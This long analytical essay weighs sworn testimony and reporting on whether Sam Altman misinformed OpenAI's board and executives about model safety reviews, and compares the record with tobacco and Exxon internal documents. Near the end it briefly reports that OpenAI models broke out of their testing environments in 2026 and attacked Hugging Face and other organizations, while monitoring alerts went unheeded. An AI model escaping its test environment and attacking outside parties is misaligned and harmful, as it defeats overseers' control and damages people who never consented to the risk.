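People outside the board gave some support to the charge of dishonesty. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he was at times deceptive with her. Yet she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors who removed him for a fuller justification. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz drew on more than a hundred people connected with Altman for their *New Yorker* investigation. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found no single decisive piece of evidence, only an accumulation of smaller episodes. Farrow said one of the more serious allegations was that Altman had deceived directors and executives about the safety testing that a product required.

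The directors' complaint became more detailed between 2023 and 2026, but their main charge remained that they could not trust what Altman told them. They said safety was one of the subjects on which he had misled them.

### The WilmerHale review and OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's reply to the former directors relies mainly on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. It was overseen by Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Altman returned as chief executive. In a December 8 update (OpenAI, 2023), Taylor wrote that they had interviewed several leading firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the previous board, executives and the board's advisers. They examined the management and governance issues raised with the previous board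 and others they found themselves.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the board. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about OpenAI's finances, the pace of its work, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

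WilmerHale also criticized how the directors removed Altman. It found that they had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders or making a full inquiry. They also hadn't given Altman, the person best placed to dispute their evidence, a chance to answer their concerns. This weakens the November announcement's claim of a "deliberative review process". Toner would presumably answer that the directors had been listening to his explanations for years.

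Some of the findings support the former directors. WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement accurately described their decision and reasons, so it accepted that they had removed Altman because they thought he was not candid. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The published summary has no finding on whether they were right about his candor. The words "did not mandate removal" don't settle that question, because a chief executive can mislead a board in ways that permit dismissal without requiring it.

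OpenAI did not publish the report itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers asked about safety processes or compared what Altman told the board with the records of model reviews. The summary does not mention ChatGPT's launch or the startup fund.

Taylor relied on the review when he responded to Toner's podcast interview. In a statement quoted by Engadget, he said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and repeated the finding that the dismissal had not been about product safety. That finding rebuts the idea that the directors removed Altman because they thought a product was dangerous, but it does not address Toner's claim that he gave them inaccurate information about safety processes. She and WilmerHale could both be right, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive over false statements about safety reviews without believing any model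 was unsafe.

Kachwala reports that the current directors replied in *The Economist* on May 30. They wrote that in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They could judge how he had treated them, but that period began after his dismissal and return, when he had good reason to be careful with a board. Most of them had also joined after the events Toner described, although Adam D'Angelo had sat on the board that dismissed Altman.

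The behavior of two directors who had voted to remove Altman is less direct evidence in his favor. D'Angelo was still on the board in March 2024, when Taylor announced the board's unanimous conclusion that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Within days of the vote, Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Their actions seem at odds with Toner's statement that all four directors had found they could not believe Altman. But Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and a director could think Altman dishonest and still prefer his return to OpenAI's collapse.

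When Altman testified in May 2026, he disagreed in general terms with the witnesses who had depicted him as dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. These answers do not establish what he told the directors about ChatGPT or safety processes.

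### What follows if the board was misinformed

Toner said the directors had no way of knowing how well OpenAI's safety processes worked. This counts against the view that the board knew the company's safety work was inadequate. Critics who cite her as proof that "OpenAI knew" must mean someone other than the outside directors.

Her claim suggests that somebody in the company knew the facts. She called Altman's information inaccurate, so she must have come to believe a different version, most likely from employees or company records. If an employee learned through their job that a review had not taken place, OpenAI would count as knowing it too under the rule of imputation.

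It is harder to say whether Altman himself knew. He could have knowingly misled the board, or he could have passed on a subordinate's mistake in good faith, like the chief executive in Posner's example who announces a clerk's wrong figure. He could also have misunderstood a rule that was still being developed. Repeated errors make the innocent explanations less likely, and Toner said it happened several times, but an outsider would need to compare each statement with what Altman had read or heard before he made it.

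Even a deliberate lie about a safety process would reveal little about a model's danger. An executive who told the directors that reviewers had approved a model nobody had reviewed might not have known whether it was hazardous.

When David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit boards, testified, Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely said that none was necessary. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. His reasoning supports the directors' decision to act, but it also shows why that decision is poor evidence about risk, since on his view they would have had the same grounds if every model had been safe.

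The outside directors knew they were not hearing enough to oversee safety, since Toner could not have been "used to" this without noticing it. Under *Marchand v. Barnhill*, fixing this was partly their own job, and it is fair to ask why Toner and her colleagues tolerated it for as long as they did. However, they were not willfully blind, because they eventually dismissed Altman, who they thought was keeping information from them.

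The directors who replaced them had more information. WilmerHale briefed Taylor's committee several times, and by the end of May 2024 the whole board could read Toner's allegation in the press. If the lawyers had compared Altman's statements about safety processes with the company's records, the committee knew whether she was right by the time Taylor replied. If they had not, the new directors may have known only that a former director had made a serious accusation, and Taylor's reply relied on a review that had not tested it.

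## Sworn testimony about safety reviews of particular models

Toner's complaint that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes is easier to judge when it concerns a particular model. Witnesses and reporters have described three such episodes. In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told the directors that reviewers had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when they had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. In 2023, according to Murati, Altman wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. Press reports sometimes merge these episodes, and one merged version describes a launch that probably never took place.

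### The trial

Most of the sworn evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which Musk filed in August 2024 and which went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. According to the German broadcaster DW, he wanted both men removed and sought about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, to be paid to an OpenAI nonprofit. His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so he did not have to prove that any model had missed a review. His lawyers raised the reviews to argue that OpenAI had strayed from its mission and that Altman could not be trusted. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*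 (2026) quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

On May 18, the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they relied on a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day and dismissed the claims. DW reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether a model had missed its review, whether Altman had lied about a review, or whether the witnesses were credible.

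### Three enhancements to GPT-4

According to Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who published a book about OpenAI in 2025, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI released a few months later. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter article about an excerpt from the book, says Hagey relied on insiders' accounts. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), which appears to draw on the same reporting, adds that Toner found this out by asking for the documentation.

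Altman's statement was specific, and Toner could check it against a record. Altman could still have made an honest mistake. A subordinate might have told him that all three had been approved, or he might have counted two nearly final approvals as complete.

It is less clear what happened to the other two enhancements. The reviewers may have rejected them, still been considering them, or never received them. OpenAI may also have dropped them or obtained approval later. Releasing them after the reviewers had rejected them would be a serious breach of OpenAI's own rules, but Hagey's story, as summarized, is only about what Altman told the directors.

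The story also slightly weakens Toner's later statement that the directors could not know how well OpenAI's safety processes were working, because a director asked for the papers and found the error. But she had to think to ask, and a board that must check its chief executive's statements one at a time will miss most of his mistakes.

Hagey's sources did not speak under oath, and OpenAI's lawyers had no chance to cross-examine them. Toner is probably one of the sources, since she was the one who asked for the documents.

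### The India test

Rosie Campbell told the jury on May 7 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

TBPN Digest reports that Altman and Brockman did not mention the breach during a six-hour board meeting after it happened, and that one independent director learned of it afterward in a hallway conversation. The people at Microsoft who ran the test presumably knew as well, and the story implies that Altman and Brockman did too. If they did, leaving it out of a six-hour meeting is hard to explain by lack of time, although they may have thought it too minor to raise. If they had not yet heard about it, their silence shows only that OpenAI had poor internal communication.

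Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that Microsoft had acted against OpenAI's advice. That would make OpenAI less responsible for the launch, but somebody there must have known of Microsoft's plan in order to advise against it. OpenAI's own failure would then have been that its executives did not tell the directors what Microsoft had done.

Microsoft first denied and then acknowledged testing GPT-4 in India. After Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, described the test to *The New York Times* in June 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said it had not used GPT-4. The company then acknowledged that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model. In 2023, after journalists wrote about disturbing conversations with the Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, the company had mentioned only older models. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's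 rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Microsoft had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so the GPT-4 trial must have come later.

Later in 2023, Microsoft told the British summit that the two companies had used their joint review process on several models, "including GPT-4". This is consistent with Campbell's testimony if the reviewers assessed GPT-4 after the India test and before its general release in March 2023. However, Microsoft also wrote that the process covered models "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". A test on members of the public using Bing looks like a deployment, and readers of that description would not have guessed that GPT-4 had reached some users before its review. Microsoft's staff may have believed that a limited trial did not count. They had little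 practice in applying the rule because, according to OpenAI's account for the same summit, GPT-4 was the first model to qualify for review.

Campbell said the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She wanted people to get used to following the procedure while mistakes would still have minor consequences. Her testimony is the best sworn evidence of a missed review, though she thought the omission did little harm. Her view of the risk is credible because she was testifying for Musk, whose lawyers would have preferred a more alarming answer.

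OpenAI's lawyers then got her to say that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI approached safety better than xAI, the AI company Musk founded. This was awkward for Musk, who presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original mission. Her comparison is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's safety work was adequate, since OpenAI could do better than xAI and still do too little.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit boards, about the India test. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer replied, according to Sarkariforms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of a Business Insider article. The "if" matters because Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman knew or withheld.

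### The alleged exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper than GPT-4 and could process longer documents, on November 6, 2023, eleven days before the directors dismissed Altman. In a video deposition that the jury watched on May 6, 2026, Murati, whose job as chief technology officer included safety, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said "No," according to a Verge report reposted by TechYes (2026).

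By Murati's account, Altman had given her a reason to skip the safety board's review of the model. She raised it with Jason Kwon, whom OpenAI had hired as general counsel in 2021, and testified that the two men had told her different things, as Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports. She said she then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*.

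Press reports of Murati's testimony refer to "a new AI model" or "one of OpenAI's GPT models". The name GPT-4 Turbo comes from other witnesses, including Ilya Sutskever, who was deposed on October 1, 2025. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him about his critical memo to the independent directors. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Kwon thought a review was needed. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said Murati had given him the information and all the screenshots in that section. He had never spoken to Kwon about it, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board.

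Eddy also asked Sutskever whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," Sutskever answered. He had thought he knew at the time, but only from what someone else had told him. He had since learned no facts that changed his view of what happened. He now thought that secondhand knowledge should prompt further investigation. He agreed that he had not contacted the people named in his memo because it "didn't occur" to him.

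McCauley gave a different version. According to Sarkariforms, the jury watched parts of her deposition on May 7 in which she said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need a review before its launch in India. The India test took place in the winter of 2022, almost a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out, and it involved GPT-4. Either McCauley combined the two episodes or the reporter did. McCauley also testified that Sutskever had emailed her dozens of pages of examples of Altman's behavior, so she may have learned about GPT-4 Turbo from him.

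Murati heard Altman's claim herself and asked Kwon about it. Sutskever heard the story from her, and McCauley probably read it in Sutskever's memo. If McCauley did, the testimony of the three includes only one firsthand account and two repetitions of it, and counting them as three witnesses to the same lie would considerably overstate the evidence.

Molo's hypothetical question to Schizer went further than Murati's testimony. Piedmont Exedra reports that it described GPT-4 Turbo being released without review and a false claim that no review was needed. Murati's testimony supports the part about the false claim but contradicts the part about the release, because she said she had made sure the review took place. Lawyers may ask an expert to assume facts they hope to prove, and Schizer said his opinions depended on Molo proving them. His answer is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo went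 unreviewed.

OpenAI's side also had grounds for questioning Schizer's opinion. He had never been an expert witness before, charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about it to explain a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He was right on this subject, because one doesn't have to understand a language model to say that a chief executive should not misreport whether someone reviewed it.

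### Whether Altman knew the claim was false

Murati could testify about what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she could not know everything Kwon had told Altman. Lawyers often hedge, and Altman may have taken a tentative remark as a decision. Someone could also have argued that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, because Microsoft described reviews as beginning when a model crossed agreed capability thresholds, and a cheaper version of GPT-4 might not have crossed a new one.

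During Sutskever's deposition, Eddy hinted at another explanation when she asked whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time. Sutskever could not remember. If someone else was running the legal department by then, Altman might have been accurately reporting that person's advice, and Kwon would not have known about it. This would be a good answer to the charge as the press reported it, which concerned "the legal department", but a poor answer to Sutskever's memo, which alleged a lie specifically about Kwon's opinion. Testimony from Kwon about what he told Altman, and when, would be better evidence than anything Murati or Sutskever could add.

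Altman testified on May 12. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was "completely trustworthy", and Altman said he believed so. When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, according to Daily Journal. DW reports that Molo told him seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* names Murati, Sutskever and Toner among the people whose testimony Molo used against Altman. It reports his general reply that he was honest, but no answer about Kwon or GPT-4 Turbo.

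Altman's general defense of his character does not address Murati's account of that conversation, but it isn't an admission either, and reporters may have left out a more detailed reply. His concession that he sometimes lied has little bearing on this episode, since most people would have to say the same under oath.

### Murati's concession and the quality of the reviews

Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had a very hard job in a complex organization, and she wanted him to lead clearly and not undermine her. She was not testifying that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous or that OpenAI's safety work was poor.

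This concession should not be read as a retraction. When a chief executive gives the person in charge of safety a false reason to skip a review, the management problem is also a safety problem. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that lawyers also asked Murati whether, by the fall of 2023, she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her, and she answered, "Not always." Her testimony is about whether she could rely on what he told her, and the former directors said something similar about their own dealings with him.

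According to TechYes' live blog *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, and that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she was right, passing a review in 2022 was weak evidence that a model was safe, so skipping one may have mattered less than it seems. But her testimony also suggests that a director thought the reviews were poor for a while, which approval records would not show. Colleagues who ran the reviews might have disagreed with her judgment.

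### How far to trust the testimony

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, and opposing lawyers can press them on how they know what they claim. In this case, Eddy established through questioning that Sutskever had no firsthand knowledge of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which someone who read only his memo might not have realized. OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to compare OpenAI favorably with xAI.

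Several witnesses had interests in the outcome. Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. Sutskever founded another competitor, Safe Superintelligence, but he testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that this interest had grown in value since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Musk also owned a competitor, and Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI called his suit mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor.

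There is good evidence that Murati did not invent her account to hurt a competitor. Sutskever's memo already contained the accusation and her screenshots in the fall of 2023, when she was still OpenAI's chief technology officer and months before Musk filed his suit. She could still have misunderstood Altman or Kwon at the time.

The jury watched Murati and McCauley testify on video. Lawyers for both sides can question a witness at a deposition, but jurors see only selected excerpts, which may omit qualifications that came before or after a short answer such as Murati's "No." Witnesses were also describing events from two or more years earlier. Sutskever, who was questioned for most of a day, could not remember exactly when he had resigned from OpenAI.

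Reporters also made mistakes. Bloomberg Government wrote that Murati had recalled Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives, while Khaleej Times reported that she said this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony. A similar error could easily explain why some coverage places GPT-4 Turbo in India. The transcript is needed to confirm which model a witness meant.

### Which process facts hold up

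The strongest evidence is that Altman and Kwon gave Murati conflicting accounts in 2023 of whether a new model needed review. She testified about both conversations, and her screenshots reached the independent directors within weeks or months. She also testified firsthand that the model then went through review, though the review file would be better evidence. The claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without review has no comparable support.

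The evidence that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's review is also good. Microsoft has acknowledged that the test took place. Campbell said under oath that it came before the review, and Hagey's story and the *New Yorker* investigation report the same order of events, although all three accounts may depend partly on the same people. It is less certain that Altman and Brockman knowingly hid the test from the directors, because that depends on when the two men learned of it.

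Of the three episodes, the one involving the three enhancements has the weakest support, because its details come from unsworn accounts, but it would be the easiest to verify. The Deployment Safety Board's approvals and the minutes or notes of what Altman told the directors would show whether he was wrong, though they might not show whether he knew it.

If these accounts are right, the outside directors knew more about particular failures than Toner's general complaint suggests. At least one of them learned about the India test in a hallway conversation soon after the board meeting, Toner learned through a request for documents that two enhancements lacked approval, and by November 2023 all three independent directors had read Murati's complaint about GPT-4 Turbo in Sutskever's private memo. They did not learn about any of these failures from the chief executive.

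## Internal documents: tobacco, Exxon and OpenAI compared

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's safety reviews comes from people who described, in 2024 or later, what they had seen and heard in 2022 and 2023. A document from the time usually proves more, because its writer did not yet know how things would turn out, and its date and list of recipients help establish who had the information and when. Witnesses can also forget details. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asks when the board used to meet, and Sutskever replies that he does not remember exactly but that "this information can be determined".

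Documents have weaknesses too. An author may be mistaken, or writing to protect himself or to get a colleague dismissed. Companies sometimes destroy their most damaging papers, and people who leak documents choose which ones to leak. A memo in an executive's inbox does not prove the executive read it, unless he answered. Critics who say OpenAI "knew" often have the tobacco and oil companies in mind, and in both cases the evidence went well beyond a few alarming memos.

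### What the cigarette companies wrote down

In 1999 the United States government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organizations under a law against racketeering, accusing them of conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking. The nine-month trial, held without a jury, began in September 2004 and included live testimony from 84 witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had committed fraud by denying, among other things, that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. She wrote that they had "known many of these facts for at least 50 years or more" (quoted in Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2016). The D.C. Circuit (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld most of her judgment.

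The appeals court's opinion quotes some of the documents. In 1977 Alexander Holtzman, a lawyer at Philip Morris, warned the company's president, Joseph Cullman, that research funded by several of the companies had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. A 1978 memo at British American Tobacco reported that "a majority of habitual smokers compensate for changed delivery", meaning that people who switch to a low-tar brand inhale more smoke to get their usual nicotine. The companies were selling such brands to smokers who worried about their health. A 1991 research report at R.J. Reynolds stated, "We are basically in the nicotine business."

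The government also had evidence that these views were widely held, which matters because a single memo might express a minority view. William Farone, a scientist who spent eighteen years at Philip Morris, testified that he never spoke to a scientist there who said smoking did not cause disease. He said executives did not dispute the science when he discussed it with them, and talked mostly about how the company should respond. The D.C. Circuit also found evidence that executives had planned their companies' priorities and strategies around the research. That comes close to meeting the strictest test of what a company knows, which requires the company to have adopted a view as its own.

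For more than forty years, the tobacco companies publicly maintained that the link between smoking and disease was an open question, though they believed otherwise. The vice president for public relations at their trade group, the Tobacco Institute, wrote to its president that they could face a finding of "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes".

The appeals court also explained how documents can prove an executive's state of mind even when nobody can show that he read them. If a company's research points to a conclusion, internal memos repeatedly acknowledge it, and a senior official then publicly denies it, a court may infer that he intended to deceive. However, the judges looked for intent in a particular person and were "dubious" of collective intent. Judge Tatel, who was on the panel, took a similar view a year later in the nuclear contractor case.

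Even this large record did not prove everything the government alleged. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" for most of the allegations but no proof that the companies had deliberately chosen not to market less hazardous cigarettes. Showing that the companies knew their products killed people did not establish what they had decided about safer ones.

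### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon's documents contain numbers, so outsiders could check whether the company's scientists were right. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers by company scientists for temperature projections. They found eight in seven internal memos written between 1977 and 1985, and another eight in five papers published between 1985 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the 16 projections, usually with outside academics, and had taken the other four from other people's work.

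The study compared each projection with the temperatures observed from the year of the document until 2019 or the projection's last year, whichever came first. One measure was warming per decade. The study counted a projection as accurate if the difference between predicted and observed warming was indistinguishable from zero at 95 percent confidence.

A scientist could fail that test by guessing wrong about future emissions, even if he understood how the climate would respond to them. The authors therefore also measured warming relative to radiative forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other human influences cause. They calculated:

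implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square meter, so the result is the warming a doubling would cause.

Ten of the 16 projections passed on warming per decade and 12 passed on implied response. Because some documents gave high, low and central versions of the same forecast, the study also counted each graph or table only once. On that count, 10 of 12 passed on warming per decade and 9 of 12 on implied response. The study therefore reports that 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure and the method of counting.

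"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" also gives each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect match and zero is no better than predicting no warming. The average was 67 percent, compared with 38 to 66 percent for the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming.

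The company's projections averaged 0.20 degrees Celsius of warming per decade, which matched, within the margin of error, what academic and government scientists were projecting independently. Exxon's scientists therefore had about as good grounds for their forecasts as anybody did, and the accuracy of their 1982 forecast was probably not luck. One graph of the forecasts appeared in a 1982 briefing that the company marked as proprietary and circulated widely among its managers, and a manager showed it again at an internal conference in 1984. This is good evidence that responsible managers received a well-founded warning, although it does not show what each of them made of it.

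ExxonMobil's main objection is that its critics' accusations are false. It has a reasonable argument in its publication record, since a company that wanted to hide climate science would hardly have let its scientists publish in journals. Supran replies, in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), that the company's own data contradicted its public statements. In 2000, for example, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that scientists lacked the understanding "to make reasonable predictions" about the climate, although the company's own scientists had been making them for about twenty years.

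Supran and colleagues are not neutral. Two of them have given expert input to lawsuits against ExxonMobil and other companies, and a grant record lists the Rockefeller Family Fund among their funders. These ties matter more for the charge of deception than for the scores, which anyone can recalculate from public documents and temperature records. The scores establish what Exxon's scientists understood. Showing that Raymond lied would also require evidence of what he had read or been told and whether he believed it.

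### Sutskever's memo to the directors

The best-known internal document from OpenAI in 2023 is a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever sent to three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. It combined screenshots with his own commentary. Sutskever was making a case for dismissing Altman, so the memo is a very different kind of record from Holtzman's warning or the Exxon briefing.

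According to his deposition, Sutskever had already told the three independent directors what he thought of Altman, and they asked him to collect supporting screenshots. The request most likely came from D'Angelo. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination". He sent the memo by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. He also sent the directors a similar memo criticizing Greg Brockman.

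Republic World, carrying a Reuters report, said Sutskever had gathered evidence for about a year, while Bloomberg Government said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. His deposition supports Bloomberg's account. He testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it, because it did not seem feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman.

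On the first page, Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against each other. He thought this behavior was costing the company trust and productivity, according to Fortune (2026). The lawyers went through several of the memo's sections with him:

- "Pitting People Against Each Other" included a dispute over Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions.
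- "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" concerned Murati and meetings at which Diane Yoon had been present. Sutskever had not spoken to Yoon about them.
- Another section alleged that Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- Sutskever also wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, for similar behavior.

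Sutskever testified that Murati had given him "most or all" of the screenshots, including texts between Altman and Brockman. He also heard the claim about Y Combinator from Murati, who told him about a conversation she had had with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. In the memo he suggested that the directors might talk to certain colleagues, such as Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so.

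The screenshots deserve more trust than the commentary. If Murati complained in writing about Altman on the day he misled her, her message is a record with an author and a date. Sutskever added an interpretation when he put the screenshots under a heading about lying, and he had not witnessed some of the events. He was also selecting messages to support a conclusion he had already reached, whereas a researcher who reports a test result doesn't usually know in advance which result his readers want.

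The memo is mostly about conduct. Of the sections the lawyers discussed, only the disputed account of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed review concerned a safety procedure. Farrow and Marantz reported a broader allegation of deception about safety testing, but that is also about what Altman told people. In the published pages of the deposition, nobody mentions a passage in which Sutskever described a dangerous test result, a model OpenAI could not control, or a safety team too small for its task. Musk's lawyers would have had good reason to ask about such a passage, although part of the deposition remains unpublished.

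Other internal papers seem similar. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that Amodei also compiled memos, and quotes Farrow and Marantz, who describe the staff documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

The memo proves that Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, gave the independent directors detailed accusations about Altman's honesty before they voted. They then dismissed Altman for a lack of candor, so the board came close to adopting that part of Sutskever's view. The memo is poor evidence that the directors knew, or even believed, that OpenAI's safety work was inadequate.

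### The emails about monitoring in 2026

In September 2026, critics of OpenAI got a document more like the tobacco companies'. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints a *New York Times* report by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, who had seen emails from two OpenAI employees to top executives. The employees were worried about how the company was testing its newest models and thought it was not properly monitoring the models' capabilities or security.

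Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees told the *Times* that OpenAI added no security protocols in response. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organizations.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri defended the company's general approach, saying it was committed to safety, took every report and concern seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and acted promptly when outside researchers reported flaws. He also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster as its models became more capable, and said it had slowed some of its AI development and was changing how it secured research and testing. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the *Times* report, gives this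 account of his reply and does not mention any denial that the emails were genuine or that executives had answered as described.

This is stronger evidence of knowledge than Sutskever's memo. The employees wrote before the attacks, so they were not reinterpreting events they already knew about, and they described a shortcoming in particular tests that were still under way. The executives replied that they were going ahead because of the release schedule, which shows that they had received the warning. The *Times* understates this evidence when it says in its headline that OpenAI "ignored" its employees, since an executive who ignores an email may never have opened it.

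The exchange therefore meets the standard that decision-makers were told, at least if the decision-makers were the executives in charge of the tests. The *Times* did not name those executives. Employees told the newspaper that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not deeply involved. The emails are not evidence that the directors knew. They also do not meet the strictest standard, because the executives did not accept the employees' view that monitoring was inadequate. The executives may have thought it was good enough, or that keeping to the schedule was worth the risk.

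Later events make it more likely that the employees were right, but the reporting does not establish that better monitoring would have stopped the attacks. In a letter to OpenAI, U.S. Rep. Casar wrote that the company's own security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, 2026, and that the evaluations continued both times. If so, OpenAI had some working monitoring, and part of the failure came after the alerts. An automatic alert is only weak evidence of what executives knew until someone shows who read it.

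Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the report would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued OpenAI over the attacks. Marcus is a longtime critic of the AI industry, but he is probably right that such emails would matter in court. A plaintiff could use them to argue that executives recklessly disregarded a warning, without having to prove that they agreed with it. OpenAI's lawyers would want the jury to see the whole exchange, including any precautions the executives believed were already in place.

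### Why the emails do not settle 2023 and 2024

In the 2026 emails, staff told executives that a safeguard was failing during tests, and the executives prioritized the schedule. No comparable exchange from 2023 or 2024 has become public. The GPT-4 Turbo screenshots come closest, but they concern whether a review was necessary.

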